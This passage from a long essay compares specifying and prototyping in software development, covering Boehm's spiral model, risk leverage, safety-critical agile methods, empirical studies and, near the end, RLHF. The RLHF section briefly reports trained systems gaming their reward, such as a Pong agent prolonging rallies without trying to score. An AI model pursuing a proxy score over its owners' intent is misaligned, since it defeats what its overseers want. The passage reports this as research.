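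Fisher also answers that there may be no problem if the prototype meets the users' main needs and nobody objects. This is a poor safeguard because users often can't see what developers leave out. Nobody in the warehouse, for example, would object to a missing backup until a disk failed.

Even a team that writes careful code can end up with a bad structure, because each round adds features to a design made for fewer of them. The first warehouse screen needed one number for each part. Three rounds later it needs promised stock, sales rates, suppliers and orders in transit, and the programmer may have added each with a quick patch. Agile developers address this by refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. safnet thinks Brooks missed this option when he advised throwing the first version away, perhaps because refactoring was harder before programmers could recompile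 every few minutes. Basili and Turner's team measured the program's structure during development by tracking how much its parts depended on one another. Refactoring takes time, however, and users who rank the backlog have little reason to prioritise it, so somebody on the team has to argue for it.

Users can also become attached to the first thing they see, or ask for a refinement of it when they need something else. In Fisher's example, a user demands online access to daily data when a timely summary report would solve the problem. Wiegers sometimes mocks up several approaches so that users can compare them. He also keeps early prototypes rough, because people hesitate to criticise something that looks nearly finished, or discuss its fonts and colours instead. First reactions can also mislead because people struggle with anything unfamiliar, and a team that removes every early difficulty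 may produce a system that suits beginners and annoys everyone else. Showing alternatives is probably the best of these precautions, though users still choose among options that developers thought of.

All of this assumes the right people are paying attention. The programmer James Shore, in *Up-Front Requirements*, recalls a project whose team held modelling sessions, watched users try a prototype, and wrote a requirements document with a screenshot of every screen. One of the two key stakeholders asked the company's liaison whether the document was right, was told "yep", and signed without reading it. The team then set priorities with the stakeholders and, in one-month iterations, built exactly what the document described.

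The team built the wrong product. The stakeholders had agreed that access control and reporting were unimportant and could wait, but the first release turned out to be unusable without them. Later, a stakeholder who had approved the screenshots revealed that he had expected a web application, not a Windows one. Shore writes that the person with the most complaints had never read the document, but it is unclear from his account whether this was the same man.

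Shore concluded that most customers cannot imagine software from a description, and he does not blame the team's technique. He compares the customers to himself as a traveller in countries whose languages he couldn't speak, where he smiled and nodded to avoid admitting that he had not understood. He now recommends showing customers "real, working, non-prototype software" and expecting to change it.

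This is one project, told from memory by someone who drew a lesson from it, and it doesn't fully support either side. The signed document did not help, and neither did the prototype or the monthly iterations, which evidently put nothing into real use before the first release. Shore's remedy would have exposed the missing access control earlier. The expectation of a web application is more like the promised stock, because one question at the first meeting could have settled it. The customers learned what they needed from a release they could not use, which is acceptable only while people can still do their work the old way.

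## The case for letting risk decide how much to specify

The warehouse manager could return to her paper ledger if a new screen failed, so her programmer could safely learn from her complaints. A team whose software controls a satellite experiment cannot learn that way, because an error may destroy the experiment. Boehm argued that developers should decide how much to specify, and how much to build and try, by working out what could go wrong and how much harm it would do. They should also decide again as the project goes on, because the risks change. He first described this process, the spiral model, in 1986 and published the better-known version in 1988.

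Boehm thought a process model should tell developers what to do next and how long to keep doing it. A waterfall team completes one document after another, while a spiral team works on the biggest threat to the project until another threat is bigger.

### One cycle of the spiral

A cycle deals with one portion of the product, which may be the whole concept or a single program. The team writes down its objectives, such as speed or ease of change, and its constraints, such as cost and deadline. It also lists ways of meeting the objectives, such as two designs and a package it could buy. When the team compares these alternatives, it often finds that it doesn't know enough about some of them to choose safely.

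If that ignorance could do serious damage, the team looks for a cost-effective way to remove it. The team may build a prototype, but a simulation, a questionnaire or a call to a supplier's previous customers may be enough. The team then develops the next version of the product, which can be a document or code, checks it, and plans the following cycle. The main people concerned with the product, such as customers, users and maintainers, then review the results and decide whether to commit to the plan.

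Boehm drew the process as an outward spiral whose distance from the centre shows the total cost so far. The early loops cost little, so a team can abandon a bad idea before spending much. He treated the whole project as a test of the hypothesis that software would improve some piece of work. If the hypothesis fails, for example because a better commercial product comes out, the team stops.

Specifying first and building first are both special cases of this process. If the main risk is an unsuitable user interface, the team writes a minimal specification and builds a prototype. If the prototype is sturdy enough to keep, the team keeps revising it and never writes the full specification, which makes the project evolutionary prototyping. If the interface is settled and the main risk is losing control of the budget and schedule, the team writes the requirements, then the design, then the code,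 as in a waterfall. If the requirements are very stable but an error would endanger the mission, the team writes a precise specification and formally derives the program from it. Most of the projects in the earlier sections faced several of these risks at once, and Boehm expected such projects to need a mixture of methods.

### How TRW used it

Boehm's main example is the Software Productivity System, a set of tools that TRW built for its own programmers. In Round 0, five people worked part-time for two or three months, two person-months in all. Their objective was only to increase productivity significantly at a reasonable cost. Their alternatives included better offices and incentives, so they might have recommended no software at all. Interviews and a study of past projects showed that large gains were possible. The team also ruled out one shared computer for the whole company, because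 TRW's projects had different levels of secrecy.

Round 1 took twelve person-months and had a more specific objective, to double productivity within five years for $10,000 per person. The company preferred to use its own local network, so the team measured a prototype's performance before relying on the network. The team put off choosing an operating system. In Round 2, it wrote the top-level requirements. One serious risk was that the tools would not suit the 100-person project that would use them first, so people from that project helped define the requirements. They redirected the work towards tools for the early stages of development, which their project was about to begin.

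The designers deliberately specified some parts in more detail than others. For a tool that traced requirements through to code and tests, they worked out the "undo" command in full, usually with prototypes, because a mistake there would have had serious consequences. They left most of the help messages and report formats for later, since errors in those would have done little harm.

Boehm reports that every project that fully used the system was at least 50 percent more productive than a cost model predicted for traditional methods. But the team had seriously underestimated the risk that projects whose software would not run on Unix would refuse a Unix-based toolset. Many did, and fewer projects adopted the system than the team had expected. This misjudgement appears in a favourable account, since Boehm was TRW's chief scientist and was describing his own method.

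A spiral team depends heavily on its skill at spotting risks. Boehm warned that inexperienced developers may describe the parts they understand in great detail and hardly mention the risky ones, which gives "an illusion of progress". The method also leaves room for interpretation. *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) reports that two student teams asked to follow it did so differently. In *The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model*, Boehm presents a later version in which teams treat missing evidence as a risk. A team that cannot show its design will fit the budget must then plan for the possibility that it won't. This helps only when someone has thought to ask the question.

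### Risk exposure and leverage

To rank risks, a team needs a common measure. Boehm's *Software Risk Management* (1991) defines risk exposure as the probability of an unsatisfactory outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause. In his example, scientists are writing the program that controls their satellite experiment. They know the experiment well but are casual about software. The satellite's manager estimates a 0.4 chance of an error that would destroy the $20 million experiment, so the exposure is $8 million.

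Helping the scientists use better methods would cost nothing extra and cut the chance to 0.1, leaving an exposure of $2 million. Hiring a contractor to check the software independently would cost $500,000 and cut the chance to 0.04, leaving an exposure of $800,000. The fee and the remaining exposure total $1.3 million, so the contractor is the better choice.

Boehm calculated how much each estimate could change before the better choice changed. He wrote that the scientists' own effort would be better if the loss were under $13 million. But he seems to have kept the contractor option at $1.3 million while reducing the loss, and recalculating both options gives a threshold of about $8.3 million.

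Engineers compare measures of different prices by their risk reduction leverage:

leverage = (exposure before − exposure after) / cost of the measure

A measure with leverage above 1 prevents more expected loss than it costs. Suppose the warehouse company is replacing its whole ordering system. There is a 0.5 chance that the new screens won't suit the staff, and rebuilding them would cost $100,000, so the exposure is $50,000. A $20,000 prototype would cut the chance to 0.2 and the exposure to $20,000. Its leverage is ($50,000 − $20,000) / $20,000 = 1.5.

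The company also faces a 0.01 chance that a disk failure will destroy its stock and order records and leave no usable copy, at a cost of 10,000. The exposure is 100, twice that of the unsuitable screens. A prototype of the screens cannot show this failure, so it would leave the exposure at 100 and have a leverage of 0. An engineer could spend 40 tracing what happens when each component fails and specifying how the system must copy and restore its records. If this cut the chance to 0.002, the exposure would fall to 20 and the leverage would be (100 − 20) / 40 = 2. The company should therefore prototype the screens and specify the backups.

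There is a little evidence that careful specification draws attention to rare cases. Kwan and Berry describe an experiment at British Aerospace in which two teams specified the same security gateway, a device that decides whether a message goes over a secure or an insecure line. One team also used a formal notation, which took about 25 percent more effort. That team asked about 60 questions, of which roughly eight (14 percent) concerned exceptional conditions. The other team asked about 40, of which roughly three (8 percent) did. The experiment compared only one pair of teams, and nobody counted the faults in what the teams produced.

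The arithmetic is least reliable for rare losses. A company can learn from past projects how often staff reject new screens, but it has probably never lost all its records, so it can't tell whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. If it is 1 in 1,000 and the analysis cuts it by four-fifths, the leverage falls from 2 to 0.2 and the analysis no longer seems worth buying. Multiplying chance by loss also treats one loss of 10,000 as equal to a hundred losses of 100, though the company might survive the hundred small losses and not the large one.

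Boehm knew that the estimates were rough, and suggested that managers score probability and loss from 0 to 10. In the satellite project, the features that let the software survive faults might slow it down too much. He scored the loss at 7 and the probability between 4 and 8, so the exposure could be anywhere from a moderate 28 to 56, the highest on the list. His answer was to "buy information" with a ten-week prototype costing $70,000. A prototype is a sensible way to check for a slowdown, but it would not settle the chance of a rare disk failure.

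His list of the ten main risks on software projects, drawn from a survey of experienced managers, also consists mostly of things a project can find out in time. Prototyping is among the remedies for six of them. All ten are risks to the project, such as unrealistic schedules, staff shortages or an unsuitable interface, and none is the risk that the finished system will injure somebody. A team that used only this list could manage its risks diligently and still overlook the people its software might hurt.

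### Five factors for choosing a method

Risk exposure can also help a team decide how much to plan overall. In a set of slides, the USC Center for Software Engineering (2002), Boehm's group at the University of Southern California, compared the exposure from planning too little with the exposure from planning too much. More planning prevents expensive mistakes, but it delays delivery and wastes effort on requirements that then change. The best amount of planning minimizes the sum of the two exposures. It is larger for a big team whose code is expensive to rework than for a small team that can rework its code cheaply.

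Few teams can calculate these exposures, so in *Using risk to balance agile and plan-driven methods* (2003), Boehm and Richard Turner proposed five characteristics that a team can judge directly when deciding how to combine the two. In plan-driven methods, such as the waterfall, developers specify most requirements before they build.

| Factor | Favours agile work | Favours plan-driven work |
|---|---|---|
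| Size | Small team and product | Large team and product |
| Dynamism | Requirements change often | Requirements are stable |
| Personnel | Experts available throughout | Experts needed mainly at the start |
| Culture | People like freedom | People like clear procedures |
| Criticality | A defect costs little | A defect can cost lives |

Criticality is the harm a defect can do. The scale rises from lost comfort to money the organisation can spare, money it cannot do without, a single life, and then many lives. The warehouse's badly ordered rows reduced the manager's comfort. Its duplicate order cost money the business could probably spare. Losing all its records would have cost money the business could not do without, but no one would have died in any of these cases.

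The more harm a failure could cause, the greater the risk at the same probability of failure, so a team can justify more analysis. The team also can't let users run into defects and report them, which would otherwise be its easiest way to learn about them. An agile team's tests only partly make up for this, because they cover only situations that somebody thought to test, and the team usually writes them for features people have asked for. Patients don't ask for protection against a fatal pump failure, so the tests may not cover it.

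The factors often favour different approaches. In Microsoft's *Agile and plan driven*, a member of a large business software project called MBF rates the project on them. Its size favoured planning, its constantly changing requirements favoured agility, and its experienced leaders could manage with less formality. Its criticality was rated in the middle, because a defect could lose critical business data. Mixed ratings like these still show where trouble is likely. Boehm and Turner advise a team in this position to separate out the parts of the system likely to change, develop those in an agile way, and plan the rest.

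Boehm (2014), in *Agility in Defense SE & Acquisition*, matched methods to typical projects. He recommended ordinary agile work for online services of low to medium criticality, whose requirements change by 1 to 30 percent a month. For business data processing, which has medium to high criticality, he recommended settling an architecture first. For security kernels and safety-critical chips, whose requirements change by about 0.3 percent a month, he recommended formal specification and verification. Even on these projects, he expected teams to work in increments of one to four weeks, so a team can specify everything precisely and still build in short steps.

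Kwan and Berry put the short-term cost of this kind of formal work, mostly in requirements and design, at about ten times that of ordinary methods. They found no study of a complete project showing that later savings make up for the extra cost. They consider it practical for systems where failure or maintenance is extraordinarily costly.

Boehm's examples pair high criticality with slow change, which makes it easy to decide how much to specify. The decision is harder when a product can kill people and its requirements also change quickly, because the product needs a specification but the changes make that specification outdated.

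### Short cycles under safety standards

Developers of safety-critical software increasingly have this problem. *Scrum and IEC 60880* (Stålhane, Katta and Myklebust, 2013) says that companies in industrial automation, such as ABB, are considering agile methods mainly because requirements change more often than they used to. Air traffic control developers moved to lighter methods earlier. According to the foreword to Boehm and Turner's book, they used "very stilted processes" in the early 1990s, but a decade later spiral development was common, with lighter methods early on for prototypes and requirements.

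Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen (2013) observe in *Safety standards and Scrum* that the safety standards all assume a waterfall model or a V-model, a form of waterfall that pairs each design stage with a testing stage. Projects run this way handle changing requirements badly. But Scrum, an agile method that divides work into short fixed periods called sprints, does not suit safety-critical software without modification.

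Boehm's 2014 slides list ways agile teams get safety wrong. The teams build the easiest features first and treat safety as a feature they can defer, though refactoring cannot make unsafe code safe. They write tests for normal operation and leave defects for the next release. They may have no training in hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. A user representative who ranks the backlog by value might reasonably put a shutdown mechanism below ten features that people will use every day. Adding the mechanism later may require changes to all ten.

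Boehm did not conclude that such teams should give up short cycles, but he wanted them to have an architecture with evidence that it would work, enough time and money for verification, and developers as skilled in safety as those at Praxis, the company that built the CDIS display system. He thought several agile practices made software safer, including pair programming, continuous integration, and writing safety tests before the code.

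He also described a US medical software company with 1,400 software staff and seven million lines of code that moved entirely to agile methods. Each release began with two to twelve weeks of architecture work, followed by three to ten one-month sprints. The company then spent a final sprint preparing the software and tested it with users for one to six months to find faults before releasing it.

Researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology developed SafeScrum for projects that must meet standards such as IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Before the first sprint, the team describes the system and its surroundings, analyses the hazards and derives the safety requirements, which it keeps in a separate backlog from the ordinary functional requirements. Between sprints, it can reorder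 the work, add functions and change its plans based on what it has just built. It validates most of the system sprint by sprint, then validates the whole system for reliability and safety at the end. SafeScrum's designers expected this final validation to be smaller than in other projects, which would make certification quicker and cheaper.

*Agile practices when developing safety systems*, by Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane, goes through 50 agile practices and describes what a team must add to or change in each to satisfy standards like IEC 61508. The evidence is collected in a safety case, a document arguing that the system is safe enough. In 2020 and 2021, SINTEF began adding security and DevOps, which combines development with running the system. One outside critique, *Introducing agile practices into development processes of safety critical software*, calls the practices of *SafeScrum*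 well justified but its safety assurance "still a work in progress".

When a team develops an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, its hazard analysis identifies that an overdose could kill the patient. The team therefore sets a requirement before the first sprint that the pump must never exceed the maximum rate for the drug. The screen layout, the wording of the alarms and the order in which nurses enter the details can still change from sprint to sprint.

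In the fourth sprint, nurses ask for larger keys, and the designer makes room by moving the decimal point key to a corner. Now a hurried nurse can enter 50 instead of 5.0. If the drug's maximum is 60, the pump meets the safety requirement and still gives ten times the intended dose. Teams that work this way therefore have to check every change against the hazard analysis, even changes to functions that look harmless. If no one notices the problem when reading the new design, the team can still find it by having tired nurses set up the pump for a simulated patient.

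## What comparisons of specifying and prototyping have found

The accounts of TRW's response time, Ou's manual and Shore's rejected release each describe one project, and the writer usually had a method to recommend. A fair comparison needs several teams that build the same product in different ways. Kwan and Berry explain that researchers rarely manage this because no company is likely to pay for a large system twice. If one did, it would be hard to separate the effect of the method from the effect of what people had learned the first time. Researchers can afford to repeat only small projects, and a method that works on those may not work on large ones.

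Programmers also differ widely in effectiveness. In a 1965 experiment comparing two ways of running programs, one experienced programmer was 28 times as effective as another with the same experience. Differences that large obscured the effect the researchers were looking for.

### Seven teams and one small program

The best-known experiment took place in a 1982 graduate course at the University of California, Los Angeles. Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, compared seven student teams that each wrote a program to estimate the cost of a software project. Boehm had published the formulas and tables the year before, which left the students to design the user interface and the file system.

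Kwan and Berry's survey and the 1995 paper by Mathiassen and colleagues describe the course in detail. Thomas Seewaldt, a co-author of the 1995 paper, had worked on the experiment. Four teams wrote specifications, presenting one for requirements in week 3 and one for design in week 6. The other three demonstrated a prototype in week 5 and did not have to write either specification. The course leaders reviewed all this work and commented on it. After ten weeks every team delivered working code, a user manual and a maintenance manual, and the researchers tried each program and rated it from 0 to 10 on four criteria.

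| Average per team | Prototyping | Specifying |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (person-hours) | 325 | 584 |
| Size (lines of code) | 2,064 | 3,391 |
| Ease of use | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| Functionality | 4.78 | 6.08 |
| Ease of learning | 4.89 | 3.71 |
| Robustness | 3.89 | 5.13 |

The prototyping teams used about 45 percent less effort and wrote about 40 percent less code. Both groups produced about six lines an hour, so the prototyping teams needed less effort mainly because they built less. Kwan and Berry explain that when someone proposed a feature, a specifying team would say, "Sure, that's just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would say, "We'll put that in if we have time."

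The four ratings add up to 18.17 for the specified programs and 18.23 for the prototyped ones, so Boehm and colleagues called their performance roughly equivalent. But this holds only for a customer who cares equally about all four. A business that keeps its only stock records in the program would probably give up some ease of learning for more robustness, which here meant protection from crashes and lost data.

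The specifying teams also produced more coherent designs, with parts that were easier to fit together. Although they thought the specified programs were better designed, most students said they would rather maintain one of the prototyped ones, perhaps because those had 40 percent less code.

Some of the gap in effort has little to do with the method. The specifying teams had to write two extra documents. They were also slightly larger, with eleven students in four teams against seven in three. The average student on a prototyping team worked about 139 hours, roughly a third less than the 212 hours on a specifying team. The prototyping students also had more experience, averaging 53 months of programming against 36, and 18 months of Pascal, the language they used, against 7.

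Experience can matter as much as method. In *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer (2009) gave people a design task with a tight deadline and let only some of them make several attempts. Those who could iterate did better, and novices who iterated did as well as experienced people who did not. If the same held at UCLA, the prototyping teams benefited from both iteration and experience.

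Seven teams are also very few. If the method made no difference, the three prototyping teams would still take the top three places on any given measure by chance once in 35 experiments, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven. An experiment with seven teams can't produce a much clearer result than that ranking, and real results are usually less clear.

The task also favoured prototyping. The user interface took up 67 percent of the code in the specified programs and 74 percent in the prototyped ones, while the cost calculations took up 7 percent or less. Users find interfaces the hardest part of a program to describe beforehand. The experiment therefore suggests only that a team building a small interactive program will probably make it easier to use, and leave more out, if it shows somebody a prototype halfway through. It offers no evidence about programs whose difficulty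 lies in their calculations or in handling component failures.

Boehm and colleagues recommended a mixture of specifying and prototyping for most large projects and many small ones, with the proportions depending on risk. Boehm developed this idea into the spiral model.

### Teams that did both

Mathiassen and colleagues tested that recommendation at Aalborg University in Denmark in 1990. They assigned the same program to two teams, five graduate students in all, and asked them to follow the spiral model. Seewaldt helped design the experiment and rate the results, to make the two experiments as alike as possible.

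The Aalborg programs scored higher than those of either UCLA group on every criterion, with 7.17 for functionality, 7.84 for robustness, 7.00 for ease of use and 6.00 for ease of learning. But the researchers warn against comparing these scores directly. The Aalborg students had better computers, graphical screens and fewer competing courses, and they had helped design the experiment. Two of the three people who rated their work were also their supervisors. The Aalborg teams worked longer than either UCLA group, averaging 743 hours, so even if the scores were comparable, they would not show that mixing the methods saves time.

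The researchers put more trust in the distribution of the scores. The specified programs were weakest on ease of use and the prototyped programs on robustness. The mixed programs had no comparable weakness, and robustness was their best score. The students who mixed the two approaches had also done the early design work typical of specifying teams and the early programming typical of prototyping teams.

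The students' diaries show that neither team using the spiral model calculated its risks. They relied on intuition and experience, and sometimes had to start a new spiral in parallel because a problem could not be left until the next cycle. The quality of their programs therefore did not come from calculating risk exposure.

Mathiassen and colleagues suggest why a mixture might work, in their Principle of Limited Reduction. A team that specifies has to simplify, so it can't be sure its picture matches the world, while experimenting keeps producing new information that the team has to organise. The warehouse programmer had both problems. His written specification left out promised stock, and after three rounds of trials he had so many patches that he needed a plan to organise them.

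In a later series of classroom experiments, student teams that combined prototyping with the spiral model again used less effort than teams that specified. Their programs were also less complex and had fewer reported defects, and the customer rated them higher. The experimenters thought their findings applied equally outside universities, but they reported that a project's success could depend on how well the team managed the spiral process. Large projects are harder to manage than student ones, so there is reason to doubt that the advantage would carry over unchanged.

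### Browsers and beta versions

To get evidence from commercial products, researchers have had to study finished projects. For *Developing Products on "Internet Time"* (2001), MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti approached 39 companies that made internet software. Seventeen supplied data on 29 projects, including versions of Netscape Navigator and Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Users of the early browsers would have struggled to state their requirements. *Product-Development Practices That Work*, an article for managers on the same study in MIT Sloan Management Review, says that in early 1996 most people would have had no idea what a browser was meant to do.

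The researchers asked 14 reviewers from magazines and websites to rate each product from 1 to 7 against its competitors at the time of launch. The reviewers then saw the panel's average scores and rated the products again. Project managers estimated how much of the final functionality existed when customers first saw a prototype and when they first received a beta, a working but unfinished version. The averages were 41 percent for the prototype and 77 percent for the beta. One project's beta had only 34 percent of the final functionality, and another's had all of it.

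Products that reached customers in a less finished state got better reviews. How finished a product was at that point, the researchers' measure of early feedback, accounted for about 36 percent of the variance in quality scores by itself. Adding the effort spent on architecture, the share of the team that had worked on more than two generations of software, and the resources the project used raised this to 54.2 percent. Team experience was related to quality only when the other factors were included.

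Quality was more strongly correlated with the functionality of the beta (−0.64) than with that of the prototype (−0.42). In this study, a prototype was something like a mock-up that could not yet run as a system. The warehouse manager likewise learned more from placing a real order than from looking at a screen. With so few products, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

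One company volunteered a project it considered successful and another it considered poorly executed. The first had followed its original design closely. The second had changed constantly as competitors released new features, and it looked chaotic to the senior manager who chose the examples. But the reviewers preferred the second project's product, and that project had also used fewer resources for its complexity.

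The study's weak point is the source of its process figures. Kwan and Berry object that "percentage of functionality" has no standard definition and that managers reported it from memory after the project had ended. A manager whose product had done well might remember involving customers earlier than he did. Companies also chose whether to take part. And a capable team may find it easier both to get an early version running and to make a good product, so early release may be more a sign of quality than a cause of it. MacCormack and colleagues found some support for this, since projects that spent more on architecture tended to assemble their first working system earlier and also got better reviews.

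### What Hewlett-Packard's customers reported

MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues (2003), in *Trade-offs between Productivity and Quality in Selecting Software Development Practices*, measured quality by the number of defects customers reported in the first year instead of by expert opinion. In 2000 and 2001, managers at Hewlett-Packard and Agilent, the company it was spinning off, answered a questionnaire about 29 finished projects. The typical project had nine people, took 14 months and produced 70,000 new lines of code. The researchers asked managers to consult schedules and progress reports, which should have made their answers more reliable than answers from memory alone.

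Again, projects whose first prototype was less finished had fewer defects and produced more code per person per day. For an application that customers first see when it is 40 percent complete, the researchers' model predicts 35.6 defects a month per million lines and 18.1 lines of code per person per day. If customers first see it at 20 percent, the model predicts 26.0 defects and 26.5 lines.

The results also partly support the engineers who specify first. Teams wrote more code per day when they finished more of the functional specification before coding. This link disappeared once the model included early prototypes and daily builds (assembling and compiling the whole program every day). The researchers suggest that a prototype can supply information a team would otherwise get from a specification. But design reviews reduced defects more than showing a prototype earlier did, and the effect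 of reviews remained in the final model. In the researchers' example, design reviews cut the predicted defect rate by 55 percent, compared with 27 percent for the earlier prototype. Parnas and Clements wanted documents so that people could read a design carefully before it became code.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The researchers began with eight practices, plus the size and type of the software, and dropped any factor that did not improve the fit. They also removed outlying projects. Their published statistics imply that the model of defects used only 20 projects and the model of productivity 19. With about a dozen candidates and so few projects, some explanations will fit well by luck, so the models probably describe these projects better than they would predict new ones.

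Lines of code per day is also an awkward measure of a method whose main benefit may be that people write less code. At UCLA the two groups scored almost the same on it, although the prototyping group had used a little over half as much effort as the other.

There is less evidence of this kind about improving specifications. Kwan and Berry describe a centre in Australia where Unisys changed its requirements process over 18 months from August 2001, bringing testers and other groups into the analysis and adopting a structured specification document. Developers said they felt more productive and less confused, and cost estimates became much more accurate. But most of this evidence consists of how people felt about a change their employer was promoting. The researchers also did not report the project's size, so readers cannot compare its figures with those from other projects.

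### Projects that were sequential only on paper

None of these industry studies compared prototyping with a true waterfall, because hardly any projects followed one. At Hewlett-Packard, teams had on average written 55 percent of the functional specification and 20 percent of the detailed design when they started coding.

The same was true at NASA in the 1980s, where the official process was a waterfall. *Resource Utilization during Software Development* (Zelkowitz, 1988) examined 13 programs that calculated spacecraft flight paths and related data for the Goddard Space Flight Center. The laboratory that monitored the work collected weekly data on what people were doing and on which component, so the figures don't depend on anyone's memory of a finished project.

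Zelkowitz wrote that the development process resembled "a series of rapids" more than a waterfall. Only 49 percent of the design work took place in the design phase. About a third took place in the coding phase, and the remaining sixth during testing. In four of the projects, around 10 percent or more of the design work happened during final acceptance testing, when the program was supposed to be finished.

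He described how people worked and did not test whether another method would have been better. But his figures make it harder to interpret comparisons that rely on managers' reports of the method used, because a team whose manager says it specified first may have redesigned the program during testing.

Zelkowitz also mentions a NASA team that built a 33,000-line prototype during the requirements phase. The prototype took 93.1 staff-months, while the 13 finished programs averaged 89.0 each. Gomaa's condition was that a prototype should cost less than a tenth of full development. Zelkowitz's *Data Collection and Evaluation for Experimental Computer Science Research* describes how hard it was to get reliable data from these projects, including a prototyping experiment, even with a weekly reporting system.

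### Prototypes and specifications written by language models

A language model can now produce a working screen from a description far more cheaply than a programmer can. In the earlier warehouse calculation, a $20,000 prototype of the new screens had a leverage of 1.5. If using a model cut the cost to $2,000 and the prototype revealed just as much, the leverage would be 15, and the company would have little reason not to build several.

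Whether such prototypes reveal as much depends on who looks at them and what they look for. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) evaluates an assistant that uses a language model to generate interface components from user stories. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online, rated the components on a nine-point scale. The median rating was eight on three criteria, including whether a component met its requirements, and seven on a fourth, the wording on the screen. People also built components both with and without the assistant. On average, crowdworkers thought the assisted components fulfilled the user stories more completely, though they preferred the unassisted version for some stories.

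This is evidence that the assistant turns a stated requirement into a screen quite well. The evaluation is closer to verification than validation, because the raters compared each component with an existing story and did not have to use it to do a job. A crowdworker given the warehouse manager's original request would have rated the useless screen highly.

Specifications have also returned in AI-assisted programming, because a model needs a description of what to write. In spec-driven development, the developer or the model first writes a specification, and the model then generates code from it. *When Spec Driven Development Pays Off*, an article in the trade publication InfoQ, attributes most of the reported gains on easier tasks to the model reasoning about the problem before coding, whether or not that reasoning produces a specification. Berry and Wing gave a similar explanation of why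 both specifying and prototyping can work for human teams.

According to InfoQ, specifications were worth the extra time and cost on hard tasks with many constraints, when the model was capable but made mistakes. They also made it easier for reviewers to see where the code departed from what the developers had agreed. Like the crowdworkers' ratings, this finding is about whether the program matches the specification, and the model would have met that standard by implementing part-number order.

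### Failures too rare to appear

Students, magazine reviewers and paying customers judged the products by different measures, but the studies that looked at early versions mostly found that showing people something early led to products those people liked better or had less trouble with. The studies found no clear reason to drop design work. The internet companies that did best spent more on architecture, the Hewlett-Packard teams with the fewest defects reviewed their designs, and the Aalborg students designed and prototyped at the same time. This is reasonable evidence for combining design work with prototyping when building ordinary interactive software.

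The researchers could not have detected a failure that is both rare and severe. The warehouse company in the earlier example had a 0.01 chance of losing all its stock and order records, and an engineer's analysis cut that chance to 0.002. If 29 companies each ran the original risk, there would be about a 75 percent chance that none of them lost their records (0.99^29 ≈ 0.75). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 0.01 and 0.002 at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 1,500 companies with the analysis and 1,500 without it. All the comparisons described here, from UCLA to Hewlett-Packard, cover fewer than a hundred projects.

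The measures would not have shown such a failure even if one had occurred. The Hewlett-Packard researchers counted reported defects, so a misspelt label counted as much as a destroyed database. The internet reviewers combined reliability with features and speed in their scores for overall quality. Zelkowitz notes that the NASA programs were usually not critical to a mission, since a failure meant only that someone had to run the program again. The UCLA raters could judge only what they came across while trying out each program.

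The closest measure in any of these studies was the robustness rating, which covered crashes and lost data. The prototyped programs at UCLA scored lower on robustness than on the other three ratings, and lower than the specified programs did. This is weak evidence, because only three teams prototyped and four wrote specifications, but it matches what Brooks and others said developers leave out of a prototype.

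## The case for releasing AI systems step by step and learning from feedback

After three rounds with the manager, the warehouse programmer could write down the requirement and test for it. Developers of AI systems often can't write such a test even after many rounds, because nobody knows how to turn "a helpful answer" into a rule that a computer can check. Instead, they ask people to judge examples, then train the system on those judgements.

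Many AI developers also learn from feedback after training. They release a new system to a few people, correct what goes wrong, and then release it to more. Training on feedback and releasing in stages both assume that people will recognize good and bad results when they see them, and that they will see the bad ones in time.

### Training a system on people's choices

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a high score. Somebody has to write the formula for the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that nobody knows how to write one for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A simple formula would probably leave something out, and the robot would earn a high score without doing what its owner wanted. They looked for a method that works even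 when people can "only recognize the desired behavior".

Their version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The system acts, and the software selects pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to score clips in a way that predicts these choices.
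3. Training adjusts the system so that its behaviour earns higher scores from the reward model.

If the reward model gives two clips total scores of a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a lead of one point means 73 percent, and a lead of three points means 95 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, since even careful raters sometimes make mistakes on easy comparisons.

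The reward model makes the method practical because it can score far more behaviour than people have time to watch. The raters gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the system did. Most were contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then spent three to five seconds on a typical pair of clips. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 of their comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, the system trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

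Those tasks had a known score, so the researchers could check the method. They also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips and land upright each time, though they had no formula for scoring a backflip. This took 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the raters' comparisons of clips at the beginning of training, the system did badly. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, so the same rally went on indefinitely. The raters had no chance to object to this because their clips came from an untrained system that could not yet play that way. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the system learns.

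### Standards that form during grading

RLHF assumes that people can judge what they cannot specify. Their judgements may still change as they see more examples, as the warehouse manager's did. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine professional developers who build products on language models. The developers had to evaluate a model's attempts to pick out names, such as those of people and companies, from 100 tweets. They wrote criteria and marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen turned the criteria into automatic checks that matched their marks as closely as possible.

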